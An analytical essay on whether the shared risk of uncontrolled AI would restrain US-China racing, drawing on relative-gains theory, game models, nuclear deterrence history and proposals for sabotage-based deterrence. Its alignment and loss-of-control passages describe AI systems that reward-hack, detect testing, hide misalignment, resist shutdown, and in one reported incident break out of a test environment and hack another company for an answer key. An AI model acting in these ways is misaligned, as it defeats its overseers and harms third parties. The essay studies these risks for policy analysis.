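# Does the shared risk of an AI catastrophe override competition between states?

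## Relative gains and the argument from shared catastrophe

According to the argument from shared catastrophe, a disaster that threatens all states alike gives them reason to restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI) despite their rivalry. The feared disaster is that humans lose control of an AI system, which could then ruin the state that built it along with every other. Some writers compare the restraint they expect with the caution that nuclear deterrence imposed on the Cold War superpowers.

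The United States and China lead in AI development, and both may in time build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence, which would be far more capable, might follow soon after. Some analysts expect the first state to reach superintelligence to hold a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. That expectation favours racing, or developing AI as fast as possible. The paper quotes President Donald Trump's case for racing: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The alternative is restraint, which means holding development to a pace that safety work can match.

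Scholars of international relations argued over a general form of this problem long before AI. A state's absolute gains are what it gets, whatever others get. Its relative gains are what it gets compared with its rivals, and they matter if a rival can use its advantage to coerce the state. A common danger should bring states together fairly easily if they care mainly about absolute gains, but even a deal that benefits everyone can fail if they care mainly about relative gains.

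### Why a state may refuse a profitable deal

Realists, who see international politics as a struggle for security and power, start from anarchy, by which they mean only that no authority above states can make them keep their promises. Each state has to look after its own security, and none can be sure what a friendly partner will want in ten years. Wealth or technology that the partner gains from a deal today can help it build weapons later. Kenneth Waltz concluded in *Theory of International Politics* (1979, quoted in Open University teaching material) that even "the prospect of large absolute gains for both parties" will not produce cooperation if each fears how the other would use its new strength.

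Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this to criticize the liberal institutionalists, who accepted that anarchy makes cooperation harder but thought international institutions could help states cooperate anyway. Grieco replied that they had misunderstood the effects of anarchy. In Grieco's account, states are "defensive positionalists" whose main aim in any relationship is to keep others from advancing relative to themselves. A state will therefore stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it believes its partners are gaining more.

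Grieco expressed the idea as a utility function:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is the rival's gain, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them, which increases with the danger the rival poses. Suppose a deal brings a state 25 units and its rival 60, the figures Lieshout (1992) uses to examine the formula in *Neo-institutional realism*. The gap is 35. If k is 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 24.5 = 0.5, and it narrowly accepts. If k is 0.8, the utility is 25 − 28 = −3, and the state rejects a deal that would have left it 25 units better off. The state starts to reject the deal when k exceeds 25/35, or about 0.71.

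Lieshout meant the example as a criticism. Grieco writes that states refuse whenever a partner gains more, but under his formula, with k at 1 or below, a state accepts any deal in which the rival gains less than twice as much as it does. Lieshout's more relevant objection here is that Grieco compares one side's gain with the other's and leaves out what happens if there is no deal. A state may hate an alliance from which its partner profits far more, but it will still join if the alliance saves it from certain destruction by a common enemy.

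The argument from shared catastrophe has the same structure, with an uncontrolled AI in place of the enemy, and Grieco's formula can express it. Suppose an agreement spares both states an equal expected loss, D, on top of the gains of 25 and 60. The state now gains 25 + D and its rival 60 + D, so D adds its full value to the state's absolute gain but leaves the gap at 35. With k at 0.8, the state's utility becomes D − 3, so it accepts the agreement if D exceeds 3. The size of D depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how far the agreement would lower that likelihood.

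For any finite k, a large enough D outweighs the gap term. Only a state that cared about nothing except the gap would be unmoved, and it would be indifferent between shared prosperity and shared ruin. The states Waltz and Grieco describe watch relative gains because they want to survive, so they would not be indifferent. For the same reason, though, if falling behind in AI would itself threaten a state's survival, the gap term could be enormous, and even a large D might not outweigh it.

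In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, the political scientist Steven Miller (2024) argues that the old debate confused causes with effects. Drawing on Robert Powell, he argues that a state's concern for relative gains, k, results from its security environment, for instance from whether attack is easier than defence. On this view k needs explaining, and a new technology can raise or lower it. Miller also draws on R. Harrison Wagner's point that goods worth fighting over are divisible, so a better share for one side is a worse share for the other. Escape from a common disaster doesn't fit that description well, since neither side can take a larger share of the safety, but the terms of restraint do, such as which side slows down more and who inspects whom.

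### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The prisoner's dilemma is one of two simple games that recur in arguments about AI races. In it, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In the typical payoffs Miller gives, each side loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 10. Both sides therefore defect, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Over three rounds, each side loses 15 if both keep defecting, but only 3 if both keep cooperating, which is why liberals put their hopes in repeated dealings. Miller objects that a game in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because there may be no next round. A decisive advantage in AI would be such a case.

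The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each side does best to show restraint if the other does, and to race if the other races. Neither wants to cheat a cooperative partner, but doubt about what the partner will do can wreck cooperation.

Concern for relative gains can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, studied when this happens. Ebina (2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* ("Relative gains and the dynamics of international negotiation"), models the concern by subtracting the rival's payoff, multiplied by a weight r, from the state's own payoff. The weight represents either the threat posed by the rival's gain or plain envy. The table applies this method to an assurance game with made-up numbers and shows Miller's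 prisoner's dilemma beside it. All entries are payoffs to one state, and the game is the same for the other state.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | The same assurance game with r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| This state races, the rival restrains | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both race | −5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| This state restrains, the rival races | −10 | 0 | −1.5 |

In the middle column, a state facing a restrained rival gets 4 from restraint and 2 from racing, so it prefers restraint. In the last column it gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing, so it prefers to race, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, the game changes when r passes 0.5. According to Ebina's summary, Snidal found more generally that the standard games become prisoner's dilemmas only when r is high. A sceptic therefore has to show that governments care a great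 deal about relative gains, or that the game was a prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

### Two powers or many

Snidal also found that the effect weakens as the number of competitors grows. For example, a state that gains 25 from a deal while its partner gains 60 falls 35 behind that partner, but it moves 25 ahead of every state outside the deal. When there are many states, one that refuses the deal will fall behind the partner anyway, because the partner will make a deal with another state. The finding is not settled. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that it depends on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions.

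This dispute may matter little for AI, because the case falls under Snidal's own exception. Relative gains impede cooperation between two actors, and they can still shape its pattern when a few states are central to the system. Rendall and colleagues write that the United States and China lead AI development and would presumably be the parties to a race. Neither could offset a loss to the other with gains over third states, since no third state poses a comparable threat. The many smaller projects (a 2020 survey that they cite counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries) mostly add developers whom a two-power agreement would have to reach, and they don't weaken the rivalry between the two leading states.

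Even between two states, concern for relative gains may delay a deal without preventing it. Ebina simulated two governments that renegotiate repeatedly, starting at 3 on a scale where 0.5 is the best joint outcome. Governments that ignored each other's gains reached about 1.16 in one round and were very close to 0.5 by the seventh. When each gave the other's payoff a weight of 0.9, they reached only 1.07 after ten rounds and 0.54 after fifty. At a weight of 1 they never moved. The slow progress at 0.9 is encouraging if there is time for fifty rounds, but a fast AI race may not allow that many.

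### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. It is hard partly because developers do not directly write a system's goals. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they reward behaviour that stands in for what they want, and Rendall and colleagues note that capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. They point to investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get rewards. Training also shows what a system does but reveals little about why. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour later, and frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them.

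Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. It does not require malice or consciousness. A misaligned superintelligence could harm people as a by-product of pursuing its goal, for example by consuming resources that they need. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and without interruption, so a system with the wrong goal would have reason to copy itself elsewhere or talk its operators out of switching it off. This reasoning applies whichever state builds the system.

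### Five premises, two conclusions

The argument from shared catastrophe needs five premises:

1. An AI beyond human control would ruin every state, whoever built it.
2. Racing makes this materially more likely.
3. Governments believe premises 1 and 2.
4. Each government knows that the others believe them.
5. Avoiding ruin is worth more to each state than any advantage racing could bring.

Premise 1 makes the loss common, so it drops out of the gap in Grieco's formula. Without this premise, a state could hope that the disaster would fall on its rival. In support of premise 2, Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is quicker and easier than building safe AGI, so a race rewards whoever skips the safety work. A race also shortens the time available for alignment research and makes joint research between the competitors much harder.

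Together with premise 5, these claims are meant to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a state that expects its rival to hold back would rather do the same than race alone toward a system it cannot control. They do not give a state a reason to hold back alone, because if its rival races regardless, the danger remains and the state that stopped may also lose its position. The argument therefore needs premises 3 and 4, which concern beliefs. For the danger to restrain governments, each must see it and expect the other to act on it.

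The evidence for premise 3 is limited. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by leading technical and policy figures and found experts in both countries worried about AI systems that escape human control, but this doesn't show that their governments share the worry. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for as long as it remains theoretical, and they see little concern for alignment in the Trump administration. They also quote a warning that casts doubt on premise 5, plausible as that premise seems. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the choice looked like "risk omnicide or lose".

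Writers draw conclusions of very different strength from this material. The strong conclusion is that shared risk leads states to restrain AI development itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) come close to it in *Against racing to AGI*, where they write that cooperation and international regulation are "far from unrealistic" once the leading nations understand the risks of a race. Their claim depends on that understanding, which is roughly premise 3.

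The weak conclusion is that shared risk leads states to cooperate narrowly on accidents while they remain rivals. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that collaborative safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail. Whoever deployed superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to align it. The weak conclusion does not need premise 5 in full. If exchanging safety methods barely changes who is ahead, the gap term is small, and a modest reduction in risk is enough to make the exchange worthwhile.

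Concern about relative gains can still hinder cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate? (2025)* warns that a leading state may refuse joint safety work for fear that it would help the rival catch up. A study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure could require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, and a partner with access to a system could plant a backdoor in it. Even so, Wasil and Durgin report initial efforts by both countries to promote international work on safety standards and risk management. These efforts support the weak conclusion, but they are poor evidence for the strong one because a government can take part in them and keep racing.

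## How mutual vulnerability works between nuclear powers

If a state's worry about relative gains depends on its security environment, some environments should make it worry less. Nuclear deterrence is the standard example. Two states are mutually vulnerable when each can destroy the other even after being attacked, so neither can gain by attacking first. Many scholars of the Cold War concluded that the United States and the Soviet Union had become mutually vulnerable, and that a lead in weapons was therefore worth much less to them than to earlier rivals.

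### Why neither side gains by striking first

Mutual vulnerability depends on how many weapons each side would have left after the other's best first strike. Even a large arsenal doesn't deter an attacker who can destroy it on the ground. To help more weapons survive, states put missiles in hardened silos, move them around on land and hide them on submarines. A state has a second-strike capability if its surviving weapons could still devastate the attacker.

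A military advantage is worth less when the other side can still retaliate. As a hypothetical example, suppose state A has 1,000 warheads on land and 200 on submarines, and that 100 would be enough to destroy state B as a functioning society. If B can destroy 90% of the land warheads but cannot find the submarines, A can retaliate with 100 + 200 = 300 warheads. If B spends heavily to raise the 90% to 95%, A can still retaliate with 250. Either number is enough to destroy B, so the extra spending does not let B attack and survive.

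Retaliation is assured because cities cannot move or hide, and neither superpower could stop a large missile attack. The number of warheads needed to destroy the rival therefore stays about the same, however many weapons the rival builds. Striking first is ruinous for the attacker. A state that can count on retaliating does not need to fire early for fear of losing its weapons, so both sides can wait in a crisis.

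*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of how mutual vulnerability works between nuclear powers. The security dilemma is that many steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. It is mild when defending is easier than attacking and severe when attacking is easier. Nuclear weapons make defence impossible, but Jervis called the result "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence" and treated it as equivalent to a world in which defence dominates. Both sides can have a second-strike capability at once, and a state can offset its rival's spending on a first strike by spending much less on protecting its own forces. Jervis put the American cost of deterring a direct attack at less than 1% of gross national product, most of it for redundant systems to insure against the worst contingencies.

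Jervis also linked this to the stag hunt, where the harm done by doubt about the other side depends on how badly being cheated would hurt. A state that could survive being cheated can watch what the other side does and respond afterwards, but a state that would be destroyed has to act on the first ambiguous sign. The central question in the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was whether the country could survive a Soviet lead. Opponents thought its margin of safety was large enough, while advocates warned that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". In Jervis's view, cooperation has the best chance when being cheated would do little harm but a complete breakdown would do a great deal, and mutual deterrence comes close to meeting those conditions.

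Jervis expected some competition to remain. Both superpowers had interests well beyond their territory, and security now depended on each believing that the other would run a high risk of destruction to protect what it valued. So a state might buy weapons it did not need in order to look resolute. Jervis thought this problem was less severe than those of the prenuclear era, because states have many ways to show resolve and are most likely to stand firm over their own security.

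In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis developed these ideas into a general account of how nuclear weapons had changed world politics. H-Diplo/RJISSF's *Roundtable 16-33* (2025) counts the book and a 1990 article by the realist Kenneth Waltz among the seminal works of the nuclear revolution school.

### Powell's model

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) built a formal model in which a state's concern for relative gains depends on its circumstances. Earlier writers had mostly traced the disagreement between realists and liberals to different assumptions about states' preferences, but Powell traced it to the constraints that states face. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* illustrates the idea with firms, which behave differently under monopoly and perfect competition even though economists assume they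 maximize profit in both.

In Powell's model, states try only to maximize their own gains, and the important constraint is how much they would lose by using force. If the losses are low enough to make fighting a real option, the side that gains less from a deal has to worry about the gap, and some deals that would benefit both sides become impossible. Those deals become possible again when the losses from fighting are too high, because the gap then poses no danger.

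In a simplified example, a deal gives a state 25 and its rival 60, as in the discussion of Grieco's formula. Each state also expects a future worth 100 if there is peace, and the winner of a war would take both futures, worth 200. With no deal, each side has a 50% chance of winning, so war would leave either side worse off on average than peace once its damage is counted. The deal strengthens the rival and raises its chance of winning to 70%.

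| | War costs each side 20 | War costs each side 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's future if it attacks after the deal | 120 | 90 |
| Rival's future if it keeps the peace | 100 | 100 |
| State's total if it accepts the deal | 65 | 125 |
| State's total if it refuses the deal | 100 | 100 |

When war costs 20, the rival will attack after the deal. The state would gain 25 now but could expect only 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40 from the future, so it refuses the deal. When war costs 50, the rival does better by keeping the peace, so the state can safely accept. The state's decision changes when war costs 40. Below that figure, the state looks like one of Grieco's defensive positionalists, and above it like the trader in liberal theory, although it cares only about its own total in both cases.

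This result is the best theoretical support for the hope that a shared catastrophe can make states worry less about relative gains. Nuclear war would do far more damage than any such threshold requires, so a rival's lead should be much less threatening, even if the two governments remain selfish and distrust each other. The result applies to another kind of catastrophe only if that catastrophe would also make exploiting a lead too harmful to the state that holds it.

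In an exchange published as *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it ignores important sources of sensitivity to relative gains other than the cost of force. Pressure short of war is one plausible source. Jervis had granted that states would use non-military instruments more freely if force were unusable, but he thought these instruments were rarely powerful enough to threaten a major state's vital interests.

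Weapons can also be useful to a state that never fires them. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that arm to deter attack or take territory, but whose arms also affect how they settle other disputes. They can agree to limit the competition only up to a point, because a state that disarms too far becomes worth attacking. Arming to deter also makes the status quo less valuable to the state that pays for it, which can make attack more tempting and force the other side to arm more. Two states in this model can therefore avoid war and still spend far more on weapons than either would like.

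### The competition that continued

*The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (Lieber and Press, 2021) argues that nuclear powers have rarely behaved as the theory of the nuclear revolution predicts. According to that theory, states with a second-strike capability have little reason to seek a lead in nuclear weapons, and can end their arms races, scale back their alliances and stop competing for strategic territory. *The Revolution that Failed* (Brendan Rittenhouse Green, 2020) makes a related case, describing how American leaders in the later Cold War sought a technological edge because they did not trust the nuclear balance to stay stable.

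Much of the effort went into counterforce, the ability to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Submarines were the hardest target. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that American intelligence had important and underappreciated success in tracking them. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, lists the main programmes they trace. The Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS) listened for submarines with fixed underwater microphones, and the Surveillance Towed Array Sensor System (SURTASS) used microphones on cables towed behind ships. The Navy and the National Security Agency also intercepted signals, and after the Cold War the United States kept developing ways to find mobile missiles on land.

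This mattered because, in the earlier example, better weapons against the land forces achieve nothing as long as the 200 submarine warheads are safe. If the rival can destroy 90% of the submarine warheads as well as 95% of those on land, only 20 + 50 = 70 survive, which is fewer than the 100 needed for assured destruction. The weapons against the land forces then become valuable. The rival would still suffer 70 nuclear explosions, but a government that expected war anyway might think the reduction in damage worth paying for.

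Both sides also built missiles suited to attacking silos. Accuracy matters more than explosive power against a hardened target. Halving a warhead's miss distance does about as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. The United States deployed 50 MX missiles from 1986, each with ten warheads and a typical miss distance of around 100 metres. The Soviet Union had 308 silos for its SS-18, most versions of which carried up to ten warheads. With ten warheads on every missile, that came to 3,080, or nearly three for each of the roughly 1,050 American missile silos of the time.

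The Soviet Union invested heavily in limiting damage too. It had a separate air defence service to protect its territory from bombers, and this service held a pre-eminent place in the Soviet military. These defences could not stop ballistic missiles, but they could reduce the number of weapons that got through.

None of this proves that either superpower could have disarmed the other. Long and Green warn readers against confusing their claims with stronger ones, and Ross expects defenders of the older view to object to how often Long and Green use words such as "likely", "could have" and "suggestive". Rodriguez (2019) concludes in *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* that both countries have kept a secure second strike for decades, partly by hiding weapons on submarines. That conclusion is compatible with Long and Green's weaker claim, because second-strike forces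 may have been less safe than analysts believed and still safe enough to deter. Even this weaker claim challenges Jervis's account, because it means that security depended on continual effort and that a state that stopped competing could not be sure of staying secure.

### Was the spending a mistake?

Defenders of the nuclear revolution can reply that the theory describes what states had reason to do, even though the superpowers did something else. Jervis made this argument in his 1984 book *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*. On this view, planners sought an advantage out of a habit carried over from conventional war, but mutual vulnerability remained whatever they believed.

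James Schlesinger, an analyst at the research institute RAND who later became US defence secretary, offered a related explanation based on organizations. He argued that history shaped Soviet military choices, drawing on RAND colleagues who thought the German invasion had inclined the Soviets to spend heavily on territorial air defence and theatre-range nuclear forces (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024). The air defence service's high standing reinforced this tendency, and the Ground Forces, which at first controlled the strategic missiles, did not share the US Air Force's interest in intercontinental strikes.

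This explains Soviet air defence well but the whole competition less convincingly, because the American services had different histories and interests, yet the United States still pursued counterforce for decades. It also had a strategic reason to do so. It had promised to defend Western Europe, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first, and the promise was hard to believe if keeping it meant its own destruction. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* explains that a president might try a limited nuclear strike, but Soviet leaders could mistake it for the start of a general war and launch everything they had. The president would therefore have a strong incentive to strike massively at the outset to limit the damage. A force able to destroy Soviet weapons made the American promise a little more credible, but it also gave the Soviet Union a good reason to feel threatened.

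The shared danger of nuclear war did not stop governments from competing for an advantage, whether or not their spending was rational. If it was rational, an advantage was still worth having despite mutual vulnerability. If it was irrational or bureaucratic, governments pursued a worthless advantage for decades, even though every official involved could understand the danger. The dispute over rationality therefore matters less to the argument that shared risk overrides competition than to the history of strategy.

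The record on war is more encouraging, since the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. Even critics of the nuclear revolution give deterrence much of the credit. According to the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Review of The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, Lieber and Press accept that nuclear weapons made war "unwinnable" and helped bring relative peace. *The myth of the nuclear revolution* (2021), a reply to their book in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, goes further, arguing that these weapons changed warfare because they can end human civilization and pose a shared risk of mutual destruction. One long peace cannot show how much was due to deterrence and how much to luck, especially given the number of nuclear accidents and false alarms. Still, both sides largely agree that fear of destruction discouraged the superpowers from attacking each other.

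That agreement does not extend to the weapons themselves. Fear of nuclear war gave each government a strong reason not to start one, but also a reason to want better submarines, more accurate missiles and better ways of finding the other side's forces. Jervis's low estimate of the cost of deterrence suggests that competition might have been even fiercer without mutual vulnerability. But anyone who cites the Cold War as evidence that rivals will restrain AI development has to explain why shared danger would slow the building of AI, when it mainly discouraged the use of nuclear weapons rather than their development.

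## Why a danger from one's own AI differs from a threat of retaliation

When one government launches nuclear missiles at another, both can identify the attack, and ruin follows because the victim decides to retaliate.

Unlike retaliation, loss of control doesn't require an enemy to decide to attack. It can happen when a state's own developers train a system, miss a flaw in its goals, and keep giving it more work and more access until they can no longer correct it. The 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was a small example. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* recounts how a model that OpenAI itself was testing used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company in search of an answer key.

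It is also hard to say when a state has gone too far. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, describes such loss as "a matter of degree, not a threshold event". Its scale runs from harmful deviations that are easy to contain, through severe damage that is hard to contain, to permanent damage. A government could move along the whole scale without taking any one step that looked fatal. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project publishes scenarios of AI development, points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that a capable misaligned system might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to.

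### What changes when nobody has to retaliate

A deterrent threat has to be believable, and the American promise to defend Western Europe was hard to believe. A misaligned AI is dangerous whether or not any government is willing to carry out a threat, so in this respect the argument from shared catastrophe is stronger than nuclear deterrence. But a government that makes a threat wants its rival to hear about it. Nobody has the same interest in publicizing the risk of an AI accident, and a developer with a promising system has some reason to play the danger down.

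Restraint also protects a state less from the danger of AI than from retaliation. A state that decides not to launch a nuclear attack avoids all the retaliation that the attack would have provoked, but a state that stops building dangerous AI removes only its own share of the danger. Suppose two states race, and each project has an independent 20% chance of ruining everyone. The chance of ruin is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36%. If one state stops, it gives up the race and still faces a 20% chance of ruin from its rival's project.

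An article published by the Lowy Institute is right that sharing a danger does not remove the reason to race. But it goes too far in concluding that, because the danger is shared and only the winner gets the prize, the rational move is to ignore the danger. In this example, a state that joins the race raises its own risk of ruin from 20% to 36%, an increase it can hardly ignore.

A leading state's restraint may do more than the example suggests. Kokotajlo argues that much Chinese progress comes from American work, through published ideas, leaks, probable espionage and training Chinese models on the output of American ones. If so, slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too. A state that is behind could not expect to slow the leader in the same way by stopping, because the ideas flow mainly from the leader.

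The danger also looks like an engineering problem, because a misaligned AI is in the state's own laboratories, where its researchers can work on it. A government may therefore reasonably hope to fix the problem and keep racing, whereas neither superpower could engineer away the danger of a large missile attack. Even if a state fixed its own systems, it might still need an agreement with its rivals.

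*Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why fixing the problem may require restraint. Safety research extends the range of capabilities that developers can handle safely, while other AI research advances the capabilities they have. When capabilities are about to exceed the safe range, developers have to stop advancing them until safety research catches up. Tests that detect danger are of little use to a developer who would lose too much by stopping. So a state can hope to remove the risk through engineering, but a race makes it harder to act on the findings.

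### Which kind of public good is AI safety?

A public good is something that nobody can keep others from enjoying, and that one party can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and a low risk of world war as examples, and considers whether AI safety is one too. If it is, states may free ride by leaving the expense to others.

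The temptation depends on how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the total can equal the smallest contribution (weakest link) or the largest (best shot) instead of the sum. The economist Scott Barrett applied similar categories to global problems and added mutual restraint, in which states provide the good by all refraining from something. In the table's example, one state makes a safety effort of 9 and its rival makes an effort of 3.

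| Type | Total safety | Example | AI safety fits if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 12 | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Harm accumulates from many systems, none ruinous alone |
| Best shot | 9 | Deflecting an asteroid | One state finds an alignment method that everyone can and does use |
| Weakest link | 3 | A dyke around an island, with each resident building one stretch | Any single uncontrolled system can ruin everyone |
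| Mutual restraint | Full only if both hold back | Not testing nuclear weapons | Nobody knows how to build the system safely |

Alignment research looks like a best-shot public good, since a method needs to be discovered only once. Free riding should be worst for such goods and mildest for weakest-link goods, where the smallest contribution determines the outcome. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed both predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. A great power might still fund the research by itself because it would gain enough from the result. But Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety work also advances capabilities, which gives the discoverer a reason to keep it secret.

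Even a published alignment method helps only if developers use it. Kokotajlo imagines one that works well but needs ten times as much computing power. A state that adopted it during a race would fall behind one that did not. The discovery would be a best-shot good, since only one developer would have to make it, but safety would still depend on the least careful developer.

That makes it a weakest-link good, at least if the careless developer's system is capable enough to ruin everyone. In the table's example, the state making an effort of 9 could cut it to 3 and be no less safe. But if its rival raised its effort to 9, matching it would be worthwhile. Each side does best to match the other, so this is an assurance game. One careless state can undo everyone's work, but states also have a good reason to cooperate if each trusts the other to do its part.

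The true case is probably less extreme. If two states each pose an independent 20% risk of ruin, the chance of avoiding it is 64%. If one state's safety work halves its own risk, that chance rises to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. This work helps even if the rival does nothing, but it can't raise the chance above 80% while the rival's risk stays the same. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) studies "weaker-link" goods of roughly this kind, where the smallest contribution matters most but doesn't alone determine the outcome.

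If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, states need mutual restraint, because any state that builds one endangers everyone, no matter how much effort it puts into safety. The strong conclusion requires this kind of cooperation, while the weak one requires only that states share safety methods as they continue to race.

### Rebuilding deterrence through sabotage

An AI accident involves no enemy decision, so some strategists propose adding a threat of enemy action. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for AI dominance, using methods that could range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja defend the idea, saying that such sabotage is feasible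 because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

Despite its name, MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur needs no second-strike capability and can stay anonymous, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who would carry it out.

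The AI Futures Project proposed a more formal arrangement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 that its announcement describes as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, open their research to each other and the public, and accept "mutually assured compute destruction". New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from China, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. Each country might also build its new data centres near the other, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either side could then destroy the other's new computing power without bombing the other's homeland.

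Fear of an accident plays some part in both schemes, but much of the restraint on racing comes from states' concern about relative gains. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a state's allies to worry if it let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. Their case that states would resort to sabotage, however, rests mainly on fear of a rival's dominance. A state with the only superintelligence might develop weapons that cancelled its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and no promise of peaceful use would reassure them. Kokotajlo likewise wants to ensure that no one can convince a major power that it is "about to be completely disempowered".

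However, fear of dominance may not be enough for the plan in *AI 2040* to work. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research group Forethought, considers what China would do if the United States broke the agreement. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own in return, whereas it would keep them if it joined the race. Destroying them could also leave China further behind, because both countries would fall back on older chips held in storage, and China's computing power would drop from about half of America's to about a tenth. China would therefore have a clear reason to destroy the data centres only if it remained convinced that a fast race would probably end in loss of control.

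Forethought adds that the nuclear analogy works against the plan, because the fear of retaliation that prevents a nuclear attack would also stop each side from destroying the other's data centres, the punishment the agreement relies on. Kokotajlo accepts that governments might hesitate to carry out this punishment if they thought a violation would probably turn out well. He replies that they would at least have gained several years of slower AI development, and that the punishment has to have serious consequences for those who use it, or states would destroy each other's computers over trade disputes.

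### Can states see the danger and act in time?

The threat of sabotage can deter an AI project only if its developers know roughly what would provoke an attack. Critics of MAIM say it lacks a clear trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have named one, fully autonomous AI research, and that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. The comparison is imperfect because a government can tell when its power grid has failed but may not be able to tell how much of a rival's research still involves people.

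Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, explains that a government might mistake a large purchase of chips for a superintelligence project when the rival was only expanding its cloud computing. It might also miss a better algorithm, which leaves little for spies or satellites to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a capable model that had cost far less than its American counterparts. *AI 2040* proposes publishing research activity as it happens, so that rival companies and governments can raise the alarm. But observers could still disagree about whether a new method was dangerous, and Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something unsafe.

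Bad information is especially dangerous when a state can gain by striking early. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack its AI projects and so wants to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing creates this pressure with or without MAIM, and that agreed warnings, inspections and lesser forms of sabotage would make it easier to manage. This is a fair defence of those measures, but they would not make MAIM as stable as mutual vulnerability, because a state that waits too long may face a finished superintelligence.

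Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND raise a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in or suffers sabotage, so the threat of sabotage may add little reason to give in. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow a determined rival, which would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and might push it towards safer methods. If so, MAIM would provide only a delay, which is less than its name suggests but could matter a great deal if safety researchers used the time well.

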